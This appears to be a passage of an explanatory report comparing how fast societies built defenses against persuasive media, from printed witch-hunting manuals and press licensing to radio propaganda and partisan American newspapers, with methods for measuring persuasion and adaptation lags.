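# How fast societies built defenses against persuasive media, from print to AI

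## What counts as a defense against a persuasive medium, and how is its speed measured?

A persuasive medium is a communication technology that lets a few people try to change the beliefs or behavior of many. Print, mass advertising, radio and social media are the main historical examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write and converse are the newest. Each of the older four gave politicians, preachers, sellers and governments a far larger audience than a speaker could gather in one place. In each case, people eventually tried to limit the harm.

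Print, mass advertising, radio and social media spread at very different speeds. Johannes Gutenberg developed his press with movable metal type in the 1440s, and according to *A History of Misinformation*, printed books, pamphlets and newspapers multiplied over the next few hundred years, first in Europe and then elsewhere. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, place the growth of mass advertising in the late nineteenth century. Radio spread within years rather than generations. Germany's regional broadcasting companies date from 1923 and 1924, and according to Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, a third of German households owned a set in 1934 and 65 percent did in 1938. Social media began to spread in the mid-2000s and reached most adults in many rich countries roughly a decade later.

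### Defenses and censorship

A defense is a norm, skill, institution or law that reduces the harm from persuasion through a medium. Norms are shared expectations with no written penalty, such as the expectation among reporters that a colleague will check a claim before printing it. Literacy is a skill of the audience, such as spotting a paid message or a familiar trick. Teachers can build it in advance through inoculation, also known as prebunking, which warns people about a manipulation technique and shows them a weakened example before they meet the real thing. Institutions are standing organizations such as press councils and fact-checking groups. Many of them rely on counter-speech, meaning messages that answer persuasion instead of removing it. Regulation is law backed by penalties, and it is easiest to enforce where a medium has a chokepoint, a stage that most messages must pass through,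 such as a licensed transmitter. These kinds overlap. Self-regulation, in which an industry or profession writes and enforces rules for its own members, can begin as a norm and become an institution.

Under this definition, a law counts as a defense only if it reduces harm. Authorities in the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended in 1933, issued 284 newspaper bans between 1930 and 1932, 99 of them against Nazi papers. Tworek (2020), in *Policy Lessons from Five Historical Patterns in Information Manipulation*, finds that such bans seemed to have no measurable effect on readership, so on that evidence they do not count as a defense.

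Governments also restrict media to protect themselves. After March 1933 the Nazi regime prosecuted people who listened to foreign radio or passed on what they had heard. The broadcasts endangered the rulers, not the listeners, who lost a source of news. Yet if the policy had worked perfectly, it would count as a success when judged only by how much persuasion it prevented. We therefore have to judge separately whether a measure protected its audience and how much legitimate speech it suppressed.

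Some rules are hard to classify as defenses. In the 1930 election campaign, German radio gave airtime to all the major parties except the Nazis and the Communists, which a supporter of the republic might well defend. In the presidential campaign of spring 1932, as Adena and colleagues record, it gave airtime only to the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg. Tworek adds that a later government can inherit the powers such rules create. Weimar officials had increased state supervision of radio to keep anti-democratic material off the air, and that supervision let the Nazis take over programming much faster once they governed. She advises "democracy-proof" media law, which means that anyone who likes a speech rule under the current president should ask how it would look under the candidate they most fear, and a measure can fail that test even if it reduces harm for years.

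### Four dates and a lag

Measuring the speed of a defense requires a start date and an end date, and each medium has several candidates for both. The table lists four dates, plus the year of invention for comparison, for two hypothetical media.

| Date | What it marks | Medium A | Medium B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The first working version | 1900 | 1950 |
| Reach date | The medium first reaches a large share of the public in question | 1922 | 1955 |
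| Alarm date | People widely and publicly attribute a specific harm to the medium | 1930 | 1960 |
| Response date | The first formal rule or organized program against that harm | 1935 | 1968 |
| Effect date | The first year with evidence that a defense reduced the harm | 1942 | 1980 |

The adaptation lag is the number of years from the reach date to the effect date, which is 20 years for medium A and 25 for medium B. Measured from invention, the lags are 42 and 30 years, so the society facing medium B appears to have adapted faster. The ranking reverses only because medium A was rare for 22 years after its invention, compared with five for medium B. Measured from the alarm date, the lags are 12 and 20 years, and medium A again has the shorter one.

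The reach date is the fairest starting point for comparing media, since the public has little to adapt to while a technology is confined to a few workshops. Its weakness is that "large share" can be defined in different ways. German radio reached one third of households in 1934 and 65 percent in 1938, so the choice of threshold changes the lag by four years. The uncertainty is far greater for print, because no one surveyed households in 1500 and a reach date for literate townspeople could fall generations before one for the whole population.

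The dates also don't have to come in order. In 1924 the German interior minister, Karl Jarres, argued for regulating radio because of the risk of uncontrolled political influence on the masses, and a 1926 rule banned political content from broadcasts. Both came years before a third of households had a radio. If an alarm is wrong about the harm, there is no lag to measure.

The effect date is usually the hardest of the four to establish. A defense may work for years before anyone collects figures on it, and a harm may fade for other reasons, such as the end of a war or the audience losing interest. Where nobody has found evidence of an effect, the lag should be recorded as at least the time that has passed since the reach date.

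### The persuasion rate

Saying that a defense reduced persuasion requires a measure of persuasion. Raw changes in votes or sales are poor material for comparison, because one message may reach nearly everyone while another reaches a few percent. Economists commonly use the persuasion rate, the percentage of people exposed to a message, among those not already convinced, whom it moves to the behavior it urges. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, the published version of their review, write it as

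f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the treatment group, which had access to the message, and C is the control group. The terms yT and yC are the shares of each group that adopt the behavior, eT and eC are the shares that receive the message, and y0 is the share that would adopt the behavior without the message. The formula assumes that the message persuades the same fraction, f, of the unconvinced people it reaches in every group. The share of a group that adopts the behavior is then y0 + f × e × (1 − y0), where e is the share of that group that receives the message. Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula.

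In an invented example, a radio program supports a candidate. In towns with good reception, 50 percent of adults hear it, compared with 10 percent in towns with poor reception, so the exposure gap is 40 points. The candidate wins 42.5 percent of the vote in the first set of towns and 40.5 percent in the second, a gap of 2 points. Dividing 2 by 40 gives 0.05, meaning that the program changed the votes of 5 percent of the additional listeners. But 40 percent of voters would have backed the candidate anyway, so only 60 percent of those listeners were open to change. Dividing 0.05 by 0.6 gives 0.083, a persuasion rate of about 8 percent.

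In real data y0 is often unknown, so researchers substitute yC, the control group's share. In the invented towns, this substitution changes the answer only from 8.3 to 8.4 percent. It is safe when few people in the control group receive the message or when the effect is small.

Both adjustments can make a large difference. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of voters received it and 80 percent would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50 percent. In their table of real studies, the arrival of Fox News on local cable moved vote shares by 0.4 points, and free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* moved them by 11.2. But the persuasion rates, calculated with a version of the formula that allows for changes in turnout, are 11.6 and 19.5 percent.

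The persuasion rate is an average over a particular audience, and it varies with the quality of the message and with what people believed beforehand. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that the usual formula does not, in general, give the persuasion rate of any actual population. Comparing towns measures the effect only on people whose exposure depends on reception, while the formula's 1 − y0 term describes the whole public. If those people were less convinced to begin with than everyone else, the calculated rate can exceed 100 percent.

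Jun and Lee therefore recommend reporting a range. Their bounds assume that reception is as good as random and that the message drives nobody away, but they drop the assumption that it works equally well on everyone. For the invented towns, with only vote shares and exposure rates known, the bounds are about 3 percent and about 89 percent. The single figure of 8 percent depends heavily on the assumption of a uniform effect.

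Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, point out that a small overall effect can mean either that the message is weak or that few people are left to persuade. The distinction is essential for dating when a defense took effect. Late in a long campaign, most of the receptive audience has already been persuaded, so each new message persuades fewer people. Researchers could then credit a defense introduced at that point with a decline it did not cause.

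They also distinguish the forward rate, described above, from the backward rate. Among exposed people who did what the message urged, the backward rate is the share who would not have done so without it. In the invented example, 45 percent of listeners vote for the candidate, 5 points of that because of the program, so the backward rate is 5 of 45, or about 11 percent. This rate is the more natural one for judging how much of an observed harm to blame on a medium.

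### How researchers isolate a medium's effect

People choose what they read and hear, so comparing a station's listeners with everyone else mostly shows what sort of person tunes in. Researchers look instead for differences in exposure that arose almost by accident. Radio produces such differences because a village's signal strength depends on the terrain between it and the transmitter, as well as on the transmitter's location, height, power and frequency. Of two villages equally far from the transmitter, one may receive the station clearly while the other gets a poor signal because it lies behind a ridge. Engineers have a standard computer model for predicting signal strength.

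The analyst holds constant the signal each village would have received over open ground, which removes the advantage of living near a transmitter and therefore, often, near a city. The remaining differences in reception depend largely on where hills happen to block the signal. As a placebo test, the analyst checks whether reception predicts how people voted before the station carried any politics, which it should not.

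Adena and colleagues could also test their result against two changes in the content of German radio, whose transmitters stayed under state influence. Broadcasts were apolitical until 1929, favored the government until January 1933, and then carried Nazi propaganda. Radio held back Nazi gains in 1930 and added to them in March 1933. If districts with good reception had simply been more or less inclined toward the Nazis, their support should have differed from that of other districts in the same direction both times. Any rival explanation would need a cause whose effect reversed when the content did, which makes this unusually strong evidence for a historical study.

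Other studies compare towns that got television or a cable channel early with towns that got it years later. A difference-in-differences study measures the change in each group and compares the two. The method relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed in parallel without the new channel, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can also run an experiment, as they did in Virginia in 2005, when they assigned free newspaper subscriptions at random.

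Signal strength measures whether people could listen to a broadcast, but many of those in range may not have listened. In 1934, good radio signals reached areas with 70 percent of the German population, but only a third of households had a set. Treating everyone in range as a listener would cut the calculated persuasion rate by roughly half. Results can also change with how coverage and violence are measured. An earlier estimate attributed about a tenth of the violence in the 1994 Rwandan genocide to one radio station. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) reexamined the case with new data. They found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas the station covered, but found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. They say their new measures of coverage and participation are more accurate than those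 in prior work.

Even a sound estimate of a medium's effect may not show how the effect came about. Gehlbach, in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, reports a finding by Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth that stronger radio signals were associated with roughly 40 percent more arrests, which may be due as much to the actions of the state as to changes in people's opinions. An average can also hide opposite reactions. Nazi broadcasts against Jews backfired in places with little history of anti-Semitism, which violates the usual persuasion rate's assumption that a message never pushes people the other way.

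Comparisons between places also miss effects that all the places share. If a medium changes national politics, or if listeners repeat what they heard to neighbors without a radio, the difference between the two groups understates the medium's influence. Munger, on the blog *Never Met a Science*, values natural experiments but complains that media researchers rank local, short-lived causal findings above broader evidence about long periods. The complaint is especially relevant to adaptation, which can take decades.

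Isolating the effect of a defense, as distinct from the effect of the medium, requires a second comparison, between places that adopted a rule or a school program and similar places that had not yet done so. Such comparisons are rare before the twentieth century. For the earlier period, historians rely on prosecutions, print runs and the order of events. From these they can show that a harm declined after a defense appeared, but seldom that the defense caused the decline.

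## How did early modern Europe respond to printed pamphlets and witch-hunting manuals?

The Protestant Reformation produced the first mass campaign of persuasion in print. In 1517 Martin Luther, a German friar and theologian, published his Ninety-five Theses against abuses in the Catholic Church. Religious printing in German then rose sharply across the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of territories that covered most of Central Europe. Much of it was pamphlets, which were short, unbound and cheap. Literate people often read them aloud to others who couldn't read. The rise was steepest in cities that turned Protestant, but Catholic cities also printed more in German. Within decades, German works on secular subjects were widely available too.

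Competition between printers affected what they published. The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold assembled data on the known books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe and found that cities with competing printers produced more Protestant content. A printer with no local rivals could refuse Luther's work to stay on good terms with the bishop, but one with rivals risked losing the sale to them. Cities with several printers might have been more open to reform anyway, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at printers' deaths, which changed competition for reasons unrelated to religion.

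*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2011) estimates that cities within ten miles of a press by 1500 were 57 percentage points more likely to become Protestant. It uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affected where presses opened but should not have affected religion in any other way. Princes and city councils usually decided a territory's religion, so a few converts in power could change the faith of thousands of people, and the estimate therefore doesn't measure the share of people whom print persuaded.

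The Catholic authorities responded with bans. In 1521 Emperor Charles V outlawed Luther's writings, on pain of loss of property and life. Bans worked in Spain, Italy and Portugal, where rulers enforced them, but most rulers in the Empire did nothing to comply (Leeson and Russ, 2017, *Witch Trials*). Printing there could not be stopped at any single point, because a book banned in one territory could be printed in the next. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg legally recognized Lutheranism. Changing churches does not in itself harm a person, so even a successful ban would have protected the Catholic Church more clearly than it protected readers. The witch trials of the same period are a better test of defenses, because the harm is beyond dispute and historians can count it from court records.

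### The *Malleus maleficarum* and the spread of witch trials

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older, but in the fifteenth century theologians and inquisitors developed a theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and belonged to an organized conspiracy against Christian society. The theory circulated in manuscript among a small group of clergy before printers published it.

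Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, published the best-known witch-hunting manual in 1487. His *Malleus maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches," combined the theology of witchcraft with instructions for investigating, interrogating and convicting suspects. Church authorities had obstructed his earlier campaigns, so he aimed the book at princes and their courts. He urged secular judges to take on witchcraft cases and relax their usual limits on torture and hearsay, and he included a papal bull against witchcraft to give the book authority. Most books of the time had a single edition, but printers in nine cities issued 28 editions of the *Malleus* by 1650. Nuremberg's city council consulted it as early as 1489, and by the 1520s it was the standard work on witchcraft in Central European libraries.

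Only a tiny part of the population read the *Malleus Maleficarum*, but its readers included the people who could order an arrest. A team of sociologists tested whether the book spread witch trials, using records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1679. About a quarter of those cities held at least one trial. The team examined whether the timing of each city's first trial was related to recent editions of the *Malleus*, trials in other cities, trade links, weather, religious warfare and local government.

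A city's odds of a first witch trial were about 30 percent higher when printers had issued roughly three editions of a witch-hunting manual in the previous ten years than when they had issued one. A first trial was rare in any given year, so this is a modest increase in a small risk. Adding nine other manuals to the count did not change the result.

This evidence is weaker than that from the radio studies that compare villages on either side of a hill. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the estimate depends on comparing periods, and other changes at the same time could have contributed. The researchers found no relationship between a city's distance from the presses and how soon it began trials, which would be a better test. They argue that books traveled easily, so distance is a poor guide to who had read one. Printers may also have issued the *Malleus*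 because demand for trials was already rising. But only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and three of those held none after 1489, so local demand, at least, does not explain where it was printed.

There is stronger evidence that cities copied their neighbors. Trials elsewhere raised a city's odds of holding its own only when they were nearby. Cities with more direct trade links had higher odds, and cities linked to other well-connected cities had much higher odds still. News of a hunt gave local officials a new reason to fear witches and an example of how to prosecute them. Print also helped spread such news. Leeson and Russ describe a woodcut that showed the public the torn bodies of four people executed at Wittenberg in 1540.

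The sociologists accept the view of most historians that religious conflict, hardship and weak control over local courts also contributed to the witch hunts. Their data support these explanations unevenly. Unusual temperatures and rainfall did not predict first trials. Religious battles in the previous decade were associated with more first trials overall, but a battle close to a city was associated with fewer. Self-governing cities that answered only to the emperor had nearly six times the odds of a first trial that other cities had, while members of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance run largely by merchants, had odds 82 percent lower. Local autonomy therefore did not always lead to persecution, although it often left nobody above the city council who could stop it.

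### How higher courts restrained the trials

Witch trials declined faster than they had spread. Hannam, a historian of science and religion, notes that they were relatively common before 1650 and rare fifty years later. The change is easiest to see in France, because its highest court began to restrain local judges while hunts elsewhere were still growing.

The Parlement of Paris was a court of appeal, not a legislature, with jurisdiction over more than half of the king's subjects, and its rulings could bind lower courts. According to Hamilton's *Pierre de L'Estoile et la sorcellerie*, it heard 41 witchcraft appeals in 1587, 26 of them from people whom a lower court had sentenced to death, and ordered eight executions. No other year in its history brought more death sentences for witchcraft. Local judges in Champagne were conducting a large witch hunt at the time, and the Parlement used its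 powers of review to restrain them.

In January 1588 the Parlement of Paris banned trial by water, in which officials bound a suspect and threw her into a pond or river to see whether she floated. That March its magistrates proposed that every witchcraft case go to appeal. The Catholic League, the militant party in France's religious wars, intervened, and Paris then came under siege. The Parlement returned to the subject in 1594, but a general rule came only in 1624, 36 years after the proposal. The rule required lower courts in the Parlement's territory to obtain its confirmation before they carried out a witchcraft sentence.

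Practice changed sooner. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, report that the Parlement approved 30 percent of the death sentences it received before 1600 (74 of 249), but 4.7 percent between 1611 and 1640. Their figures come from the historian Alfred Soman, the first to work through the court's criminal archives. In *Sorcellerie et justice criminelle*, he argues that French criminal justice in this period was far more humane than historians had assumed.

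The magistrates mostly objected to the evidence. A pact with the devil left nothing for a court to examine, so convictions usually depended on confessions, which usually depended on torture. An imperial code of 1532 and a French ordinance of 1539 had already limited torture. Under the imperial code, torture was supposed to yield facts that only a guilty person could know and that officials could then check. Demonologists, the scholars who wrote about witchcraft, replied that witchcraft was an exceptional crime and the ordinary rules could not apply. The French jurist Jean Bodin argued that under regular procedure not one witch in a million would be punished.

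The Parlement refused to treat witchcraft as an exception, but its review did not always save the accused. Jeanne Patarde, a villager from near Sens, told the magistrates in 1603 that her accusers had tied her up, threatened to cut off her head and made her confess. The magistrates ordered a local inquiry into her sanity and church attendance. Hamilton recounts that after a year of hearings they relied on her earlier confession to attending a witches' gathering, and she was executed in August 1604, still insisting on her innocence.

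Why would a higher court be more cautious than a lower one if its judges also believed in witches? Johnson and Koyama answer with a model of two regions. Each local court can bend the rules of evidence to satisfy public demand for a trial. Doing so calms its own district, but it also confirms to people in the other region that witches are real, which increases demand there. If both courts act alone, each departs from the rules by

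s = q/(1 + g − b)

Here q is the fear of witches from sources such as bad weather and ideology, g measures how much a court loses by departing from the rules, and b, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly one region's trials raise fear in the other. If q and g both equal 1 and fear doesn't spread between regions (b = 0), each court departs from the rules by 0.5. If b is 0.5, each departs by 0.67, because it also responds to fear created by the other court. A central court responsible for both regions takes into account the harm that a trial in one does to the other, so it permits fewer departures.

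To test the idea, Johnson and Koyama compared 21 French regions over three periods between 1550 and 1700. They had no direct measure of how closely the crown supervised local courts, so they used tax revenue per person, reasoning that a state that collected taxes effectively also needed consistent courts. The number of regions with at least one witch trial fell from 12 in the first period to seven in the second and three in the third. Within a region, when tax revenue per person rose by one standard deviation, the expected number of trials fell by more than half. The estimate controls for each region's permanent characteristics, the size of its cities and, in some versions, changes that affected all of France.

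The result held without Paris or Alsace, although the statistical evidence was weaker in some versions. Five or six regions account for most of the trials, and other things that discouraged prosecution could have risen alongside tax revenue. Two individual hunts give some direct evidence, because a higher authority stopped each one after local officials had let it grow. In 1609 Pierre de Lancre, a magistrate with wide discretion in the Basque country, had about 70 people executed in less than a year, until an appeal to the regional parlement and the king led to his recall. In 1670 an apprentice weaver named Bacqué toured about 30 villages in the southwest and identified 6,210 people as witches. Local officials began proceedings against them, but Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the king's finance minister, annulled the cases and sent Bacqué to the Bastille.

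Leeson and Russ explain both the rise and the decline of witch trials differently. They collected records of 43,240 people tried across 21 European countries and of 424 battles between rival Christian denominations. In their account, Catholic and Protestant authorities prosecuted witches to show undecided believers that their own church offered better protection from the devil. Trials were most intense where the churches competed for followers, as in Germany and Switzerland, and declined after the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religious map of the Holy Roman Empire in 1648. They find that the strength of the state was unimportant compared with this competition.

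Much of the evidence fits both theories. Spain executed very few witches, and it had a firmly dominant church and a centralized Inquisition that told its officers to look for natural causes first. Germany had fierce religious competition and no effective system of appeal in witchcraft cases. The Parlement of Paris is a better test of the two theories, because its approval rate had collapsed well before 1648, in a country that religious war had only recently divided. Competition between churches may well explain why demand for trials was so high in some places, but judges in northern France stopped meeting that demand before the competition ended.

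### Skeptics in print

Critics of the trials also used the press. In 1563 Johann Weyer, physician to a German duke, published a long attack on witch-hunting, and a French translation followed in 1567. He condemned learned magicians, but argued that the poor old women who confessed to witchcraft were ill with melancholy and had harmed nobody. Bodin answered him in *De la démonomanie des sorciers*, published around 1580. He dedicated it to the president of the Parlement of Paris and criticized the court's caution. Pierre de L'Estoile, a Parisian diarist with friends and relatives among the magistrates, owned both books.

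Counter-speech like Weyer's did not stop the trials. Leeson and Russ estimate that 60 percent of the prosecutions in Europe's witch hunts took place between 1560 and 1630, so the worst decades came after Weyer had made his case. A judge inclined to prosecute could rely on the *Malleus* or Bodin instead, and villagers, who often pressed for the trials, were unlikely to read a physician's treatise.

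Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who had ministered to condemned prisoners, criticized how the courts reached their verdicts. In *Cautio criminalis*, published anonymously in 1631, he argued that torture made innocent people confess and name accomplices, so each trial produced suspects for the next. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz later credited Spee with persuading Johann Philipp von Schönborn, the ruler of Würzburg and later of Mainz, to end the burnings in his lands. If Leibniz was right, Spee succeeded by convincing one man who could give orders to the courts. The protection did not last in Würzburg, where the final execution took place in 1749, according to *The End of Witchcraft Prosecution*, a table of final cases by region.

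The skeptics' wider influence on belief is doubtful. Educated Europeans still believed in witches after their courts had largely stopped convicting them, since judges only had to doubt the proof to spare the accused. William Blackstone, the leading English jurist of the eighteenth century, still maintained in the 1760s that denying witchcraft contradicted scripture. Some historians even reverse the usual explanation and think that a general decline in witch beliefs helped change how the elite saw the world.

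### The Index of Forbidden Books

The Catholic Church's main response to print was the Index of Forbidden Books, a list of works that Catholics could not print, sell or read without permission. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman version in 1559, after several universities and governments had compiled their own lists. A revised edition followed in 1564, and the Church kept the Index in force until 1966.

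The economists Sascha Becker, Francisco Pino and Jordi Vidal-Robert digitized the Church's lists of banned authors and works and compared them with records of printing. They found that the bans led printers to publish less by the listed authors. The lists covered science, social thought and the arts as well as Protestant theology, and the study also found that censorship slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. Printers' compliance shows that the Church could enforce its bans, but it doesn't show whether the bans made readers better off.

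Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix of UCLouvain estimated how much Church censorship reduced Italian scholarship between 1400 and 1750. In their model, a scholar chooses between safe subjects and subjects that the Church may condemn. A ban removes some books from circulation, so later scholars have less to learn from. It also makes the risky subjects less rewarding, so talented people move to safe ones. When censorship began, banned authors were on average more accomplished than others. The gap later narrowed, as the model would predict if able scholars were changing fields. They conclude that censorship reduced their measure of average output per scholar by about 30 percent, and they attribute half of that loss to scholars choosing different subjects.

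The 30 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe an Italy without the Index. The direction of the effect is more credible than its exact size, because Italian scholars also lived through wars, plague and a shift of trade toward the Atlantic.

In practice the Index protected the Church's authority over doctrine, although the Church said it was protecting souls from error. Readers lost access to arguments, and authors lost their audience. Catholic censorship could even block a defense against the witch hunts. The *Malleus*, with its papal bull, had been on sale for a century when Cornelius Loos, a priest in Trier, tried to publish a treatise against the trials in the early 1590s. Church officials seized the manuscript while a Cologne printer was working on it, imprisoned Loos and made him recant.

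### Licensing, libel and the stamp tax in England

England had a central means of controlling print that the Empire lacked. A royal charter of 1557 gave members of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, a near monopoly on printing. The crown confined almost all presses to London and required official approval before publication. In return for their monopoly, the Stationers searched for illegal presses, so licensing combined state censorship with self-regulation by a trade that profited from the system.

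The licensing system broke down in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that had enforced it. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643, and the poet John Milton attacked it the following year in *Areopagitica*. A new Licensing Act followed in 1662. In 1664 the authorities executed the printer John Twyn for treason over a tract arguing that the people could call a king to account.

England's Licensing Act lapsed between 1679 and 1685, and in 1695 the House of Commons let it expire for good. Members complained mainly about the Stationers' monopoly, searches of private houses and delays to trade, and few argued for a general right to publish. Newspapers multiplied, and London had a daily paper by 1702. Most papers were openly partisan and remained so until norms of neutral reporting developed much later.

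England's witch hunts did not return after press licensing ended in 1695, when the higher courts were working. This suggests that unlicensed print was not the main danger. *The End of Witchcraft Prosecution* dates England's last execution for witchcraft to 1684 and its last trial to 1717. The country's worst hunt took place in East Anglia in the 1640s. Johnson and Koyama attribute it to witch-hunters who exploited the collapse of central authority during the civil war. Press control was also weak in those years, so that decade alone cannot separate the effects of weak press control from those of weak central authority.

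The government still had the law of seditious libel, which made it a crime to publish material that brought the state or its officers into contempt. Unlike licensing, it applied only after publication, but the threat of prison encouraged printers to censor themselves. Truth was no defense, because an accurate accusation could damage a minister more than a false one. In 1704, at the trial of the journalist John Tutchin, Chief Justice John Holt said that no government could survive unless the people had a good opinion of it. Judges also let juries decide only whether the defendant had published the words, and decided for themselves whether the words were criminal. Parliament let juries decide that as well in 1792, and in 1843 it allowed defendants to argue that a statement was both true and published for the public benefit.

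Parliament added a financial control in 1712, a stamp tax of a halfpenny on each copy of a newspaper printed on half a sheet, a penny on each full-sheet copy, and a shilling on every advertisement. *The Spectator*, a popular daily of essays, raised its price from a penny to twopence and closed before the end of the year. Several other papers grew to six pages so that they counted as pamphlets, which were taxed a small amount per edition rather than per copy. Parliament closed this loophole in 1725. It later raised the newspaper tax to fourpence, then cut it to a penny in 1836 and abolished it in 1855.

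None of these measures was well designed to protect readers from deception. Licensers could block false reports, but they were appointed to block hostile ones, so an honest critic of the king ran a greater risk than a dishonest supporter. Seditious libel law shielded ministers in the same way. The stamp tax was the same for accurate and fraudulent newspapers, and it fell hardest on poor readers. Governments could also use public money to support papers that favored them. The Stationers gained from licensing until 1695, and established newspapers later gained some protection from cheaper rivals. The three measures do not count as defenses because there is no good evidence that any of them reduced harm to the public.

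### The four dates for the witch hunts

The clearest dates come from northern France, where one court left records of both its rules and its decisions. The relevant public is the magistrates and clergy who could read the manuals and act on them, not the whole population.

| Date | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reach date | About 1520 | The *Malleus* becomes a standard work in Central European libraries |
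| Alarm date | 1563 at the earliest | Weyer publishes his attack on the trials |
| Response date | 1588 | The Parlement of Paris bans trial by water and proposes compulsory appeal |
| Effect date | About 1611 | The start of the period in which the Parlement approves fewer than 5 percent of death sentences |

The adaptation lag is about 90 years. For France as a whole it is closer to 130, since a third of the regions that Johnson and Koyama studied still held trials between 1610 and 1649. It is even longer in parts of the Empire. Counting from the first edition of the *Malleus* in 1487 would add about 33 years to each figure.

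The alarm date is the weakest of the four. It rests on one author, Weyer, rather than on widespread public alarm, and he blamed the devil's deceptions and the cruelty of judges, not the printing press. By a strict definition, there may never have been an alarm about print. The Parlement could reduce the harm without anyone identifying print as the problem, because every legal execution had to go through the courts, where it could enforce its rules whatever the local judge had been reading.

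But its authority extended only to the courts. *Decriminalisation was not an event* traces the persecution of supposed witches in France into recent history, including a murder in 1935.

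## When and why did newspapers become less partisan?

Most American newspapers of the nineteenth century openly served a political party, much as London's papers had after English press licensing lapsed in 1695. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) reports that 89 percent of political dailies in large US cities declared a party affiliation in 1870. No higher authority could restrain them, yet by 1980 only 9 percent of American dailies called themselves Democratic or Republican. Scholars disagree about when the papers' conduct changed and whether the cause was money, politics or professional ethics.

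### How parties paid for newspapers

Much of the parties' support for newspapers came from public funds. *Do Newspapers Serve the State?* (Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues, 2014) describes how state officials gave friendly papers contracts to print laws, notices and legislative records, often at inflated prices. In Wisconsin in the 1850s, these contracts supplied about half the revenue of the large party papers in the state capital. Legislators there could also order 30 copies of a newspaper a day at public expense. Editors also received government jobs. In 1868 Ohio's Democratic legislature made the editor of the *Ohio Statesman* a senate clerk, and he received 462 days' pay for one year.

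Cities had similar arrangements. An 1888 law let Brooklyn pay four official party newspapers up to $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars) to publish its ordinances. Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, adds that parties expected their members to subscribe to the local party paper and gave its reporters better access to political meetings. In return, the paper had to support the party's official decisions and keep opposing views out. When the Detroit *Free Press* refused to support Horace Greeley, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1872, it risked losing its status as a party paper, and its editor had to raise money to buy out an owner who disagreed with him.

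The resulting bias affected which events papers reported as well as their editorials. As late as the 1890s, a typical Republican paper called its own party's rallies "monster meetings" and often left out the Democratic ones, while Democratic papers did the reverse. Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, also notes that Washington correspondents in the 1870s and 1880s routinely took second jobs as clerks to the congressional committees they covered.

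### The growth of independent papers

Gentzkow and colleagues collected the declared political affiliations of general-interest, English-language dailies in 152 cities. Between 1870 and 1920, the independent share of these papers rose from 11 to 62 percent, and their share of circulation rose from 26 to 73 percent. These figures include papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic." Without them, independents made up 40 percent of papers in 1920.

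Most of the increase came in the 1870s and the 1910s. Until 1910 it came mainly from new papers that began as independents. In the 1910s it came mainly from existing papers, as a net 62 switched to independence and 26 new independents opened.

A paper could call itself independent and still favor a party, so the three economists also examined the language papers used. In a collection of scanned newspapers, "slander" and its variants appeared about one-twelfth as often as the neutral word "January" in the 1850s, and about one-thirtieth as often by the 1920s. Use of "honest," a common compliment for a paper's own candidates, fell by about half from the late nineteenth century to the 1920s. Books had dropped the word decades earlier, so the change in newspapers was not just part of a general shift in English prose.

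They then compared coverage of two Republican scandals, using 17 newspapers for each. In September 1872 the New York *Sun* reported that Congressman Oakes Ames had distributed shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railroad construction company, to influential politicians. Four of the eight papers that supported President Ulysses Grant published nothing that month about the letter that exposed the scheme, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. In the first two paragraphs of each article, the Republican papers used "lie" or a synonym an average of 1.6 times, compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant papers.

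The Teapot Dome scandal began in April 1922, when the *Wall Street News* reported that the government had leased a naval oil reserve to a private company. This time, the papers studied used almost no insulting language. But Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury still left out bad news for their party, printing nothing about the oil leases for more than two weeks. Readers' main protection was the growth of other papers, since an independent daily in the same city would usually carry the story.

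### The economic explanation

Gentzkow and colleagues argue that partisanship became too expensive. Paper was the largest cost of an early newspaper. In 1851, the newsprint in a four-page copy of *The New York Times* cost about as much as the penny readers paid for it. Manufacturers then learned to make paper from wood pulp instead of rags, and between 1870 and 1910 the inflation-adjusted price of newsprint fell by four-fifths. Presses also improved. A good press in 1850 made 12,000 impressions an hour, while presses in the 1890s could print and fold at least 24,000 twelve-page papers an hour.

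Cheaper production and growing cities created a much larger market for newspapers. Daily circulation in the large cities rose from 1.4 million in 1870 to 20.5 million in 1920. Advertisers paid more to reach a larger audience, and advertising rose from 50 percent of newspaper income in 1880 to 64 percent in 1910. Losing a reader therefore cost a publisher advertising revenue as well as the price of a copy.

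The economists' model describes an owner deciding whether to print a story that may hurt the owner's party. The owner prints it if

C(a − c) + rθ > 0

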